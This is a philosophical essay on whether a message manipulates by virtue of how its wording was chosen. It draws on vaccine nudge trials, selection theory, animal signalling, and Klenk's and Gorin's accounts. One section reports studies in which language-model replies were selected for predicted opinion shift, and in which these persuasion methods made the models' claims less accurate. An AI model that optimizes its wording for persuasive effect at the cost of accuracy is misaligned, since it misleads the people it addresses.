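# Judging Manipulation by How a Message Was Made

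## Two identical letters with different histories

People usually place manipulation somewhere between giving a person reasons and coercing them, but philosophers disagree about what sets it apart. Most accounts focus on a message's content or its effect on the recipient, while process-based accounts focus on how the wording was produced. On these accounts, a message can manipulate because someone chose the wording by finding out what works on people, even if every word is true. Critics of advertising and political campaigning have long had related worries, which have grown now that software can write, test and rank messages in bulk.

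In an invented case, Anna and Ben are both 70, attend the same clinic, and get identical letters about the flu vaccine. The letters truthfully explain that flu can set off heart trouble as well as fever, that the vaccine lowers the risk, that it is free at their age, and that the clinic has doses this week.

Anna's letter came from her doctor, who asked herself which reasons ought to weigh most with a patient like Anna. She crossed out a point about missed workdays, since Anna is retired, and put the point about the heart first because she thought it the most serious. Ben's letter came from the clinic's outreach office. The office sent each of 200 variants to a batch of patients and kept the one with the highest sign-up rate, scoring them on nothing else. Some of the other 199 were accurate and dull, some played on guilt, and a few overstated the danger. If one of those had got the highest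 rate, Ben would have received it instead.

Many people will say that nothing is wrong with Ben's letter, since it gives him the same four true and useful facts that a conscientious doctor gave Anna. Others will feel that the office has handled Ben rather than talked to him. It wanted whatever wording produced a sign-up, and from Ben's point of view it was luck that the winning wording was informative.

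Real vaccination campaigns come fairly close to this. In September 2022 Danish researchers randomly assigned 964,870 people aged 65 and over to usual care or one of nine electronic letters, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Risk of heart problems makes Danes get flu vaccination* (2023). One version, as listed by the medical news site MDedge, cited the previous year's 78 percent uptake among older Danes and asked for help in beating it. Another warned that low uptake puts loved ones at risk. Only two strategies raised uptake above usual care, both slightly. Uptake was 80.12 percent under usual care, 80.85 percent when the plain letter was sent twice, and 81.00 percent when the letter mentioned that the vaccine may also protect the heart.

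The researchers then used those findings to choose letters for a trial the following season among 299,881 younger adults with chronic illnesses (Lassen, Johansen and colleagues, 2024, *Electronic Nudge Letters to Increase Influenza Vaccination Uptake*). All six letters worked this time. *Electronic nudges to increase influenza vaccination* reports uptake of 39.8 percent with the heart letter, against 27.9 percent with no letter. The heart letter now had a history partly like Ben's, since its earlier success helped to explain why people received it. But it also gave them a medical reason, so a message that wins a test need not be a trick. The Danish researchers, however, wrote a handful of letters with some thought and then tested them, which is much milder than scoring 200 variants on sign-ups alone.

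An American trial shows that the most effective message may have little to do with anyone's judgement. In *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies*, researchers sent Walmart pharmacy patients one of 22 text reminders or none. The most effective reminder told patients, in two texts three days apart, that a vaccine was "waiting for you". Neither experts nor lay people had predicted that it would do best. A pharmacy that then adopts the text does so because it had the highest vaccination rate. Whether "waiting for you" gives patients a reason to get vaccinated is debatable, since the phrase is true of any dose in stock.

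### Persuasion, manipulation, reasons and causal history

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, feels or does by communicating with them, whether for good or ill. A doctor who convinces a patient to quit smoking and a swindler who convinces him to hand over his savings both persuade him. Rational persuasion means persuading by giving reasons, and coercion works by force or threat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), writers commonly contrast manipulation with both, but there is no agreement on whether all influence that is neither counts as manipulation. The entry begins with ten everyday tactics that people readily call manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and charm, and each standard definition has trouble with some of them. Ben's letter uses none of the ten, which is partly why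 it is a hard case.

A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of believing or doing something, and a cause is anything that helps to bring it about. The vaccine lowers Ben's risk of heart trouble, which is a reason for him to take it. The letter's arrival on a slow Tuesday may be a cause of his taking it, but it isn't a reason to. One sentence can give a reason and also be a cause. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, built her account of manipulation on this difference. She wrote in 1995 that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". The sentence about the heart in Ben's letter does justify signing up, but the outreach office staff chose it for the effect they expected it to have on him.

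A message's causal history is the set of events that explain its wording, including which alternatives somebody dropped and why. The history of Ben's letter includes the 199 losing variants, although he will never see them, and the history of Anna's includes the crossed-out point about workdays.

### Content, mind and history

Someone who suspects manipulation can look in three places. The obvious one is the content, starting with whether the claims are true. Even a completely accurate letter might mislead through what it includes or leaves out, such as a common side effect. Anna and Ben received the same content, so this check gives the same result for both.

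Receiver-side accounts instead locate manipulation in the listener's mind, in an influence that bypasses or spoils the listener's reasoning. Some evidence suggests, for example, that patients are more likely to choose an operation when a surgeon gives them a 90 percent survival rate than when she gives them a 10 percent fatality rate. The two figures are equivalent, so a check on truth finds no fault with either. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, a survey of the field, list several such accounts under the heading "process views". By process they mean the way an influence works on a person, for instance by staying hidden or by bypassing reason, not how the sender chose or produced the words. If Anna and Ben both read carefully, think about their hearts and sign up for that reason, a receiver-side account has to treat them alike.

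The letters differ only in their history, so anyone who objects to Ben's but not Anna's must find the fault there, or in something the history reveals, such as the office's attitude to its patients. Moti Gorin's example of a politician, which Jongepier and Klenk retell, also suggests that the fault can lie outside the message. The politician finds out that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office, while caring nothing for the environment herself. The voters reason well from sound arguments to a true conclusion, but Jongepier and Klenk still think that this looks like manipulation, because she uses the voters as instruments. A reader may reasonably answer that she is merely a cynic and that the voters have lost nothing.

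The weak form of the process-based claim is that a message's history is one factor in whether it manipulates, alongside its truth and its effect on the listener. The strong form is that the history alone determines whether it manipulates. Michael Klenk's indifference view is close to the strong form. It holds that manipulators try to influence someone by a method they did not choose in order to reveal reasons.

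The strong claim seems both too broad and too narrow. It counts Ben's letter as manipulative, however true the letter is and however sensibly Ben responds to it. It doesn't count a doctor's letter as manipulative if she sincerely chose each sentence to inform, even if her clumsy writing panics her patients into signing up. A defender may accept both verdicts and say that the doctor made a mistake but didn't manipulate anyone. The weak claim avoids these results, but its defenders need to explain how much history matters relative to everything else. It is also much harder to refute, because a critic has to show that history never makes a difference once content and effect are fixed. People who object that identical messages deserve identical verdicts are making this claim.

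### Whether it is manipulation and whether it is wrong

Whether Ben's letter is manipulative and whether writing it was wrong are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse because "manipulative" is already a criticism in ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them the identification question (which influences are manipulation?) and the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). Merging them has awkward results. For example, if manipulation is every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and manipulation is always wrong, then dressing up for a job interview is wrong.

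Few philosophers think manipulation is never justified. The encyclopedia's example is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. One common view is that manipulation is always wrong to some extent, so the interrogator has a reason to prefer a method that isn't manipulative, but the lives at stake outweigh the wrong. Another is that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which a case like this cancels, so there is no wrong to outweigh. Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that when a manipulative act is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right.

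Jongepier and Klenk also borrow from Allen Wood a practical argument for keeping the questions apart. People explain what is bad about social media by saying that it manipulates its users. If "manipulates" just meant "influences wrongly", that would explain almost nothing.

Whether the outreach office manipulated Ben and whether it wronged him are separate questions. Someone could think that it manipulated him and was right to, given what flu does to people of 70, or that it did not manipulate him but still wronged him, say by experimenting on patients without asking. The health benefits bear on whether the office acted wrongly but not on whether it manipulated him, and the same goes for official approval. The research ethics committees for the Danish capital region decided that the trial described by Lassen and colleagues needed neither ethical approval nor informed consent, because it did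 not restrict the participants' autonomy. That may well have been the right decision, but it does not settle whether any of the letters were manipulative, since on most accounts manipulated people also go on making their own choices.

### How a language model writes

Much of the current interest in these questions comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model uses the words so far to compute a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word). It picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the choice is random, the same request can produce a different letter each time, so anyone who wants 200 variants of a vaccination letter can make the same request 200 times.

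The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the numbers inside the model until it predicts a very large body of existing text well. They can then have people or another program rate the model's replies, and adjust the numbers so that highly rated kinds of reply become more probable. Even if a model trained this way writes to Ben only once, with no rival drafts, what the raters rewarded will have shaped the letter.

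Developers can also leave the model unchanged and use best-of-n selection, in which they generate n candidates, score each and send the one with the highest score. The scores often come from a reward model, a model trained to predict a rating or a reaction.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) selected replies by how much they were predicted to change people's opinions. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far each reply would shift a person's belief. At every turn of a new conversation, a language model then produced at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted shift. Over seven turns, about the average length in the experiments, the model would write at least 84 replies and the participant would read seven. With two openly available models, this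 selection moved opinion a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Training the models to copy 9,000 successful dialogues made no reliable difference. Across the whole study, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The winning letter Ben received happened to be true, but someone talking to such a system has less reason to expect that of the replies they see.

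The scoring does not need a real listener's reaction, so a message can be chosen on a guess about its effect. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), language models predicted how individual people would rate health messages on a five-point scale, and the researchers selected the 5 to 25 messages with the highest predictions. The predictions were rough, and one version built on GPT-5 got the content rating right 47 percent of the time.

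*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did in text conversations about British policy. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. When the researchers held it to human message lengths and typing speeds, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, which suggests that its advantage lay mostly in how much information it could deliver. That sounds more like Anna's doctor than like a trickster, but the researchers had instructed the AI to rely on information because earlier work had identified this as the most persuasive strategy. In the 2025 experiments it was the best of eight strategies, 27 percent more persuasive than telling the model to be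 as persuasive as it could. The AI gave people a great many apparent reasons because giving reasons had proved persuasive in earlier tests.

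## What it means for a message to be selected for its effect

The outreach office picked Ben's letter, which was true, but did not pick it for being true. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober made this kind of statement precise by distinguishing selection of a thing from selection for a property. His example is a child's toy, a closed cylinder containing several discs, with holes that get smaller from the top disc down. The balls inside come in three sizes, and the big ones are red, the middling ones yellow and the small ones green. Shaking the toy sorts the balls perfectly by colour, with the green ones at the bottom, but only because each colour matches a size. A small red ball would also have ended up at the bottom. In Sober's terms, there was selection of green balls, but selection for being small.

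Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. The first occurs when having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. The second occurs when organisms that have the trait do better on average, for whatever reason. Hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises, so natural selection favoured animals with thumping hearts, but only because those hearts also pumped blood.

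Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that natural selection can make this distinction when two traits always occur together. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replied that this is an ordinary question about causes, which experiments can help answer. A drinker who wonders whether the whisky or the ice is making him tipsy can try whisky without ice and then iced water without whisky. Similarly, a geneticist can take two genes that always occur together and knock out each in turn.

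The same method works on Ben's letter. The 200 variants are the population, and a variant "survives" if the office keeps sending it. If the office cuts the sentence about the heart, tests again, and gets fewer sign-ups, there was selection for mentioning the heart. But if the sentence stayed in and the vaccine did nothing for the heart, patients reading at home would have no way to tell, and just as many would sign up. So there was no selection for truth, just as there was none for the colour of the balls.

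A test of effectiveness can select for truth if someone who would notice a falsehood can affect the score. If the local pharmacists had read the letters and told patients which ones were wrong, false letters would have lost sign-ups, and being true would have helped a letter win.

A message is selected for its effect when its wording is used because it moved people more than the alternatives did, or because somebody expected it to. A message that moves people only as a by-product does not qualify. A message selected for its effect may still be accurate, polite and good for the reader.

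Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also objected that what a sorting device sorts for depends on what its user wants. A cook sieves flour to get the smallest bits, while a prospector pans for the largest. Sober agrees that somebody has to stipulate "the name of the game" before anyone can say whether the toy selects for small balls or big ones, but either way it selects for size and not colour. In Ben's case, the office's scoring rule settles what the letters are selected for, which may not be what the staff care about. The staff may want healthy patients, but if the score counts only sign-ups, a letter that gets people to book and then not turn up could win.

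Somebody typed the winning variant before any patient saw it, and the testing never changed a word, so it seems odd to say that the letter has its wording because of its success. According to *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson, 2013), Sober argued similarly that natural selection cannot explain why an individual organism has its traits rather than others. On this reasoning, the test explains why Ben received this variant, and the person who typed it explains why it reads as it does. That seems right for a single round of testing, and explaining why Ben received the variant is enough for the definition, which concerns why this wording is in use. Repeated rounds also help explain the wording itself. If the office writes 200 variations on the winner and tests those, the later drafts contain phrases that nobody would have typed if the earlier ones had failed.

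### Functions without intentions

The office staff knew what they were doing. To see whether a message can be selected for its effect without anyone intending it, we can use a theory that explains what things are for without starting from someone's purpose.

Larry Wright's article "Functions" (1973) defines a thing's function as an effect that it has and that explains why it is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the heart's function. Thumping is also an effect of the heart, but it doesn't explain why animals have hearts. Philosophers call this the etiological theory, from the Greek word for cause. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, wrote that much of the literature over the next twenty years in effect refined Wright's idea. Sandra Mitchell's dissertation, *"Why" Functions* (1987), extended the approach to cultural practices, which can meet Wright's condition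 if people select them from a variety of options because they have some consequence.

The theory needs some limits. Christopher Boorse described a man who is too obese to exercise and who stays obese because he doesn't exercise. His obesity persists because it prevents exercise, but preventing exercise is hardly its function. The standard formulation that Buller gives helps exclude this case by requiring that the trait won out "over alternative items" because of its effect. The man's obesity never competed with anything, whereas Ben's letter competed with 199 others.

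Ruth Millikan's version suits messages better than Wright's, because it covers things that people copy and things that fail to work. In rough summary, *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives two ways an item can get a function. The item can be a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that had a certain effect, and the item exists because they had it. Or it can be the product of something that has the function of bringing about the effect, and that normally does so by making items like this one. In either case, the item can fail to have the effect and still have the function. A mating display that attracts nobody still has the function of attracting a mate, and an advert that a copywriter wrote to sell soap has the function of selling soap even if it sells none.

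Millikan applies the theory to words, grammatical forms and customs as well as organs. She also accepts a consequence that many readers find absurd. Suppose scattered molecules come together by accident into an exact double of you. The thing in its chest pumps blood, but on Millikan's theory it doesn't have the function of pumping blood, because it has the wrong history. Anna's and Ben's letters are a similar case, since they are word for word identical but only one has the function of raising sign-ups by whatever wording works.

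Her defence of that verdict is hard to apply to letters, however. She says she is offering a theory of what functions are, just as chemists have a theory of what gold is, and that fictional doubles no more refute it than fool's gold refutes the chemists' theory. She adds that in the real world nothing as intricate as a body ever arises without the right history, so present properties are a reliable guide to function. But a clear, accurate letter about flu can easily come from either a conscientious doctor or a mass test, without any cosmic accident. Millikan's theory lets us say that the two letters have different functions, but it doesn't explain why Ben should care.

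### Animal signals

Biologists have described communication this way for decades, without assuming that the sender intends anything. In a 1978 chapter on animal signals, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued against thinking of signals mainly as a way of sharing information. When a male cricket sings, a female walks to his burrow, so he gets her there using her muscles rather than his own. Dawkins and Krebs called this manipulation, but they used the word much more broadly than its moral sense and did not suppose that the cricket has a plan.

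John Maynard Smith and David Harper gave a fuller definition in *Animal Signals* (2003). A signal is an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, that evolved because of that effect, and that works because the receiver's response has evolved too. The second condition is selection for effect, and it excludes things that merely happen to influence others. Mosquitoes find people partly by the carbon dioxide in their breath, but exhaling didn't evolve to attract mosquitoes, so biologists call the breath a cue rather than a signal. The last condition excludes force, such as a stag shoving a rival backwards.

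A stag's roar is a signal that makes rivals back off. It is also fairly accurate, because a bigger stag has a longer vocal tract, which gives its roar deeper resonances that a small stag can't easily fake. The roar evolved because of its effect on rivals, and that effect depends on its accuracy. If any stag could sound huge, rivals that ignored roaring would do better than rivals that heeded it, and after enough generations roaring would stop working. The rivals play the same role here as the pharmacists did for the flu letters.

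Ben's case differs from the biological one because his response to official letters did not evolve alongside the office's tests. People do learn to throw away letters that waste their time, but slowly, and the office can go through 200 variants in a few weeks. So the biology shows that signals can have functions nobody intended, and that selection for effect sometimes keeps signals honest. It gives much less reassurance when the sender adapts faster than the audience.

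### Algorithms that nobody meant to be manipulative

People say that an app's algorithm manipulates them, although an algorithm presumably intends nothing. In a blog post, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson explain why we can't make sense of this just by counting as manipulation any influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making, whether or not it is intended. Suppose someone sets off in Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. This bypasses Daniel's reasoning, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. The four philosophers want an account that includes the algorithm and excludes Daniel's case, and they develop an intention-free view in their chapter "Manipulative Machines" (2022).

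The etiological theory can separate the two. Whatever affected Daniel about the other person presumably wasn't there because it affects people that way, just as breath isn't there because it draws mosquitoes. An app may well offer one more video at bedtime because doing so kept earlier users watching. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, also reads "no accident" as a matter of function rather than intention. But having a function doesn't make an influence manipulative, since an ambulance siren also sounds as it does because of its effect on drivers.

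### Two tests for selection

Someone who wants to know whether a message was selected for its effect can ask whether the sender would still have chosen it if it had worked less well. They can also ask why the sender chose this wording rather than another.

The counterfactual question has to specify how much less well the message does. Suppose that 31.2 percent of the patients who got Ben's letter signed up, against 30.9 percent for the runner-up. If his letter had done half a point worse, the office would have sent the other one. But if the runner-up had reached only 22 percent, his letter could have done eight points worse and still won. "Less well" therefore has to mean "less well than the best rival", or a letter that won by a wide margin will seem not to have been chosen for its success.

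The counterfactual and contrastive tests usually agree, but not always. Suppose Anna's doctor first tries her letter on twenty patients, planning to rewrite it if it frightens them or if nobody replies. It goes fine, and she sends it out. She would not have sent it if it had worked much less well, so by the counterfactual test the letter was selected for its effect. But she put the heart before the missed workdays because she thought the heart more serious, so by the contrastive test it was not. The counterfactual test isn't much use, because nearly every sensible speaker would drop a message that failed completely, and the test counts all of their messages as selected for their effect.

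The tests can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the head of the outreach office sees that letter A beat letter B and sends A for that reason. If A had lost, he would have sent it anyway, because his brother wrote it. By the counterfactual test, A was not selected for its effect, although he did choose it for its score. Philosophers call this problem overdetermination, and Sober mentions it as a reason to be careful in moving between causes and counterfactuals. Since "selection for" is a claim about causes, the contrastive test is the better guide, and the counterfactual test is useful evidence when there is no backup reason.

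A drawback of the contrastive test is that its answer depends on which alternative the message is compared with. The doctor sent this letter rather than nothing partly because letters get people vaccinated, so its expected effect helps explain why she sent it. But she ordered its points by how serious she thought each one was, so the expected effect doesn't explain their order.

A letter can also score highest by luck. Suppose the office sends each of the 200 variants to 500 patients, and that every variant would in the long run persuade exactly 30 percent. By chance alone, the measured rates will have a standard deviation of about two percentage points, and the best of the 200 will typically come out at around 35 or 36 percent. The office keeps that one. On Sober's definition, the letter was not selected for any of its features, because none of them caused its high score. Biologists would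 call this drift. Millikan's second route gives a different answer. The testing procedure has the function of supplying letters that move patients, so the letter inherits that function even though it is no better than the rest. Her answer seems more useful here, because any complaint Ben has about how the office chose his letter can hardly depend on whether the sample was large enough.

### Some hard cases

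Suppose a nurse writes a letter in one go and it persuades nearly everyone. The letter was not selected for its effect, because its success came after the wording and can't explain why she chose it. But a first draft can also be selected for its effect. If she tried out three openings in her head and kept the one she thought would scare people most, she selected it for its effect. The definition includes expected effects, and the alternatives don't need to have been written down.

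A slogan can be selected for its effect without anyone comparing wordings. "An apple a day keeps the doctor away" rhymes, so people remember it and repeat it, while duller advice about fruit disappears. It fits the etiological theory well, since the wording is in circulation because of its effect on hearers. But that effect is that they remember it, and many of them may never have eaten an extra apple. A slogan can be selected for being easy to repeat without being selected for being persuasive, so describing it as "selected for effect" is incomplete without specifying which effect.

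An exact copy is an easier case. If a village clinic copies Ben's letter because it did so well in the city, the copy exists because of the original's success, so it inherits the function by Millikan's first route. This holds even if the person at the photocopier knows nothing about the test and is only following the city's recommendation. If a doctor who has never seen Ben's letter happens to write the same words, the result is a double and does not inherit the function.

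The hardest of these cases is one where the sender comes to endorse the message. A doctor joins the outreach office, reads the winning letter, checks each claim, decides that these are the reasons patients ought to have, and keeps sending it. Whether the letter is still selected for its effect resembles a question in biology. Sea turtles dig nests with their front legs, but they had legs long before they came ashore to nest, so digging doesn't explain how they got them. Some biologists use "adaptation" only for the reason a trait first became common, while others include the reason it remained common. The letter's function can never change on the first usage, but on the second it depends on what now keeps the letter in use. If the doctor would withdraw the letter on learning that the claim about the heart was wrong, and would keep it even if a livelier letter scored two points higher, then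 it is now in use because of her judgement rather than its score. If she approves of it but would still replace it with whichever letter scored highest next month, it is still selected for its effect. The second usage seems better for messages, because senders can change their reasons for sending something, and it would be strange if that never counted.

### Does everyone's speech have this history?

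Someone might object that all speech is shaped by other people's reactions. A toddler says "milk" because the word has brought milk before. Anna's doctor puts the serious point first partly because, over thirty years, she has watched patients stop listening when she began with statistics. If the doctor's letter was also selected for its effect, the definition doesn't distinguish it from Ben's.

Part of the answer is to track what past reactions selected, and for what effect. English speakers kept the word "heart" because it gets hearers to think of hearts, which explains why both letter writers can use it but not why the office chose one arrangement of ordinary words over 199 others. Being understood is also a different effect from being obeyed. If the doctor changed her habits when patients couldn't repeat her point back to her, their reactions selected her style for clarity, but if she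 changed them when patients didn't book, their reactions selected it for compliance.

This doesn't fully remove the objection. A good doctor will have noticed both, often in the same patients, and may not know what she learned from each. Some selection for effect then went into her letter, though much less than went into Ben's. A defender of the definition should probably admit that selection for effect comes in degrees, and that the line between the two letters is less sharp than the invented case makes it look.

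### Which stretch of history counts

Philosophers who study knowledge call a related difficulty the generality problem. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs. In "The Generality Problem for Reliabilism" (1998), Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pointed out that every particular process belongs to many types at once. Suppose someone looks out of the window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree outside. The process was seeing, but it was also seeing through glass in daylight and identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves. Some of these types are more reliable than others, so reliabilism can't determine whether the belief is justified until somebody says which type matters. Conee and Feldman asked for a principled way of choosing the type, and argued that no existing proposal provided one.

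A message's history raises the same problem, and we also have to decide where the history starts and stops. The health service decided to promote the vaccine because it prevents illness. A clerk then copied the facts in Ben's letter from a medical leaflet, taking care to get them right, and his version won the test. If we look only at the clerk's work, the history is much like that of Anna's letter, but if we look only at the test, Ben's letter was selected for its effect. The whole history is a sincere public health campaign with a mechanical step in the middle. The answer also depends on how we describe the history, since "a health worker wrote it" and "it scored highest of 200" are both true.

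The contrastive test gives a partial answer, since it picks out the stretch of history that explains a particular difference. If Ben asks why the letter discusses flu rather than shingles, the explanation is the health service's decision. If he asks why he got this wording rather than one that played on guilt, the explanation is the test used to choose the wording. The choice of stretch is therefore not arbitrary, but it depends on which question is asked, and the definition doesn't settle which question matters morally. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks history alone determines whether the letter manipulates Ben, because that view needs one verdict on the whole letter. It matters less to someone who treats history as one factor among several, since that person can object to how the office chose the wording without objecting to its decision to write to Ben about flu.

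## Accounts that define manipulation by how the means were chosen

Aristotle thought an honest debater and a sophist, who wins with arguments that only look sound, could have the same skill. In the first chapter of the *Rhetoric*, he wrote that someone is a sophist because of his choice, meaning the purpose he uses his skill for. He was classifying people rather than messages, and he didn't claim that a sound argument becomes bad when a sophist uses it.

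In section 53 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant condemned the orator's art of winning people over before they have had time to judge for themselves, even in a just cause. He liked clear and vivid speech, and he admitted that an orator can get people to do the right thing, but he thought they ought to do it because they see that it is right. He objected partly to the orator's reason for choosing his words, which is their power over the audience, and partly to their effect, which is to move people like machines to a judgement that won't survive calm reflection. Ben read his letter at home, in his own time, and would probably reach the same conclusion if he read it again tomorrow. So the only objection left to the letter is to how the office chose its words, and Michael Klenk has tried to define manipulation by that alone.

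### Klenk's indifference view

Klenk gave a two-part definition in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022). A person M aims to manipulate another person, S, if and only if:

- M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- M disregards whether the method reveals to S whatever reasons there may be for S to do, think or feel it.

As a rough gloss, the manipulator thinks "I want you to do this, so I'm using this method, and I would have chosen it even if it revealed none of your reasons for doing it." The thought need not be conscious. Klenk's example is a meditation app that sends its users reminders. We can ask whether the designers would have used the reminders even if they had shown users no reason to meditate, and on his definition the answer "yes" points to manipulation. (The article prints "no" here, which must be a slip.)

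A father may know that vegetables are good for his son, but promise him a cartoon because that gets him to eat them. The father cares about his son's reasons to eat vegetables but not about revealing them, so he manipulates him. Klenk accepts that such parents manipulate their children, and that officials also manipulate people when they arrange people's options so that they choose better without learning why.

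Klenk's definition does not depend on how the other person responds. He was arguing against the popular view that manipulation is hidden influence, which implies that a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride has not manipulated him if the buyer notices. Klenk thinks this view puts the responsibility on the wrong person and encourages governments to train the public to spot tricks instead of restraining the people who play them. He acknowledges that his own theory covers manipulating but not being manipulated, so we can use it to conclude that the outreach office acted manipulatively, but not to determine whether Ben was manipulated.

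Klenk at first called the manipulator careless, but he later preferred "indifferent", because manipulators often plan with great care. He also changed the definition. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) says that influence that pursues a goal is manipulation when a wish to reveal reasons does not explain the choice of method. This shifts the focus from the manipulator's attitude to why the method was chosen. For example, some software tests several versions of a web page and automatically publishes the winner. A shop owner who switches it on may only want more sales, and may not know that the winning page makes subscriptions hard to cancel. She never intended to trick anyone, but a wish to reveal reasons does not explain why customers see that page.

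The later wording can apply even without a human manipulator. A "watch next" suggestion has the function of keeping people watching, and Klenk's view, read in terms of functions, counts it as manipulative if revealing reasons isn't its function. This reading fits the etiological theory well, but it also counts much of nature as manipulative, since revealing reasons isn't the function of a cricket's song either. Klenk could restrict his view to creatures that can respond to reasons, though a theory of human manipulation should probably explain why that restriction matters.

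### The politician who argues well

The most important case for views of this kind is Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters good arguments only because arguments win votes. Klenk imagines a demagogue who learns that voters are rational and fully informed, and so switches to good arguments. Klenk thinks the demagogue would still be manipulating them, because he would care only whether his tactics worked.

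But by Klenk's own gloss, the demagogue isn't a manipulator, simply because his audience is hard to fool. He would not have used this argument if it had revealed no reasons, since an empty speech would have lost him the election with these voters.

Klenk recognizes a version of this problem in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, an undated manuscript. Suppose you can communicate with Mr Spock, the strictly logical *Star Trek* character, only by sending him written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so it would be impossible to manipulate him, which Klenk thinks is wrong. He therefore adds a second condition, that the method must actually reveal reasons, and counts anyone who breaks either condition as a manipulator. This doesn't help, because a proof sent to Spock meets the new condition too. It also wrongly makes a manipulator of the sincere doctor whose clumsy letter panics her patients.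 She chose the letter to inform them, but it revealed no reasons.

It would be better to ask whether the sender would have dropped the reasons if something else had worked better. The demagogue would have, and so would the outreach office, which would have sent Ben a letter that played on guilt if that had worked better. Anna's doctor would not. The wording in terms of explanation can give the same verdicts only if Klenk also requires that the sender value revealing reasons for its own sake. Without that requirement, the politician would not count as a manipulator, because she does aim to reveal reasons, as a means to votes, and that aim helps explain her speech. The manuscript comes close to this requirement when it denies that a manipulator ever pursues revealing reasons "as a final end".

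That requirement is demanding. A defence lawyer may use sound arguments because they usually win, and be ready to use a weak one if the jury will like it. Many people would say that she is doing her job. Klenk writes that a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine isn't manipulating people, even if he doesn't care about the goals of everyone who walks past. But if he would switch to a jingle as soon as jingles sold more, it is hard to see how he differs from the politician.

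### Gorin on tracking reasons

Gorin's working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* describes a more elaborate plan. I intend to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and I'm afraid you won't believe it, so until then I give you sensible advice and sound arguments and criticise other people for lying. Gorin thinks that if you later read my diary, you could reasonably conclude that I was manipulating you all along, even when I was telling you the truth.

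Gorin's explanation is that manipulation fails to track reasons. Someone sincerely trying to persuade you by argument will normally stop if she notices that her argument is unsound, even if you haven't noticed, because she wants you to be convinced for the right reasons. I want you to trust me and don't care why, so if you do have good reasons for what you come to believe, he regards that as a kind of luck. Ben was lucky in the same way when the winning letter turned out to be informative.

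However, this example may seem manipulative largely because of the planned lie. Suppose I plan no lie and give you good advice for the rest of your life because I want to keep you as a customer. This is close to Kant's shopkeeper in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. Kant denied that the shopkeeper's honesty has moral worth, but he did not suggest that the customers had any complaint, and few people would say that the shopkeeper manipulates them.

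Gorin makes a distinction that Klenk's definition doesn't. Some manipulators want people to act against their reasons. Others, like the future liar, want people to do something reasonable, but not because it is reasonable. Paternalists want people to do what they have reason to do because they have reason to do it, but pick whatever method will get them to do it. The outreach office's staff are paternalists if they want healthy patients, but more like the liar if they only want to meet a target for sign-ups. Both could run the same test and send Ben the same letter, so a view based only on how the method was picked will treat them alike. Anyone who thinks the paternalistic office is less bad has to consider the staff's goals too.

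Gorin also treats failure to track reasons as a moral fault. He begins with the principle that influencing people in this way is wrong, then makes an exception for people who can't respond to reasons, such as a drunk man waving a gun. But that exception would also let a doctor steer a cognitively impaired patient into a dangerous procedure with almost no benefit, so Gorin narrows it.

### The argument from variety

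The case for defining manipulation by the choice of means can be put as a short argument:

1. Manipulative acts have no content in common and do not all work by the same mechanism.
2. What they do have in common is why the manipulator picked the method, which was for its effect and not in order to reveal reasons.
3. So manipulation consists in picking a method for that kind of reason.

Gorin's examples support the claim that manipulation has no common content or mechanism. A man competing with a colleague for a promotion openly tempts her, a recovering alcoholic, to drink again, so manipulation need not deceive. A son whose mother has dementia lets her mistake him for her dead husband so that she will go to hospital for treatment of an infection, so manipulation need not harm. A cafeteria manager puts the most profitable dishes at the front of the queue, and nobody seems to lose any autonomy.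 The future liar engages his victim's reasoning and offers good reasons, so manipulation need not bypass reasoning.

Most people will agree that the colleague is a manipulator. The politician and the future liar are the clearest cases of manipulation by good argument, but we will call them manipulators only if we already think that a speaker's motive can make good arguments manipulative, which is what the argument is meant to show. Without these two cases, someone could still hold that manipulation always impairs the listener's thinking in some way, through a false belief in one case and a craving in another.

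Manipulation may also have no common factor. Marcia Baron, for example, treats tricking people and pressuring them as different forms of it. Klenk objects that a list of this kind inherits the faults of every item on it, and that it makes regulation harder because each kind would need a different remedy. The worry about inherited faults is fair, but the difficulty for regulators is no evidence that manipulation is one thing.

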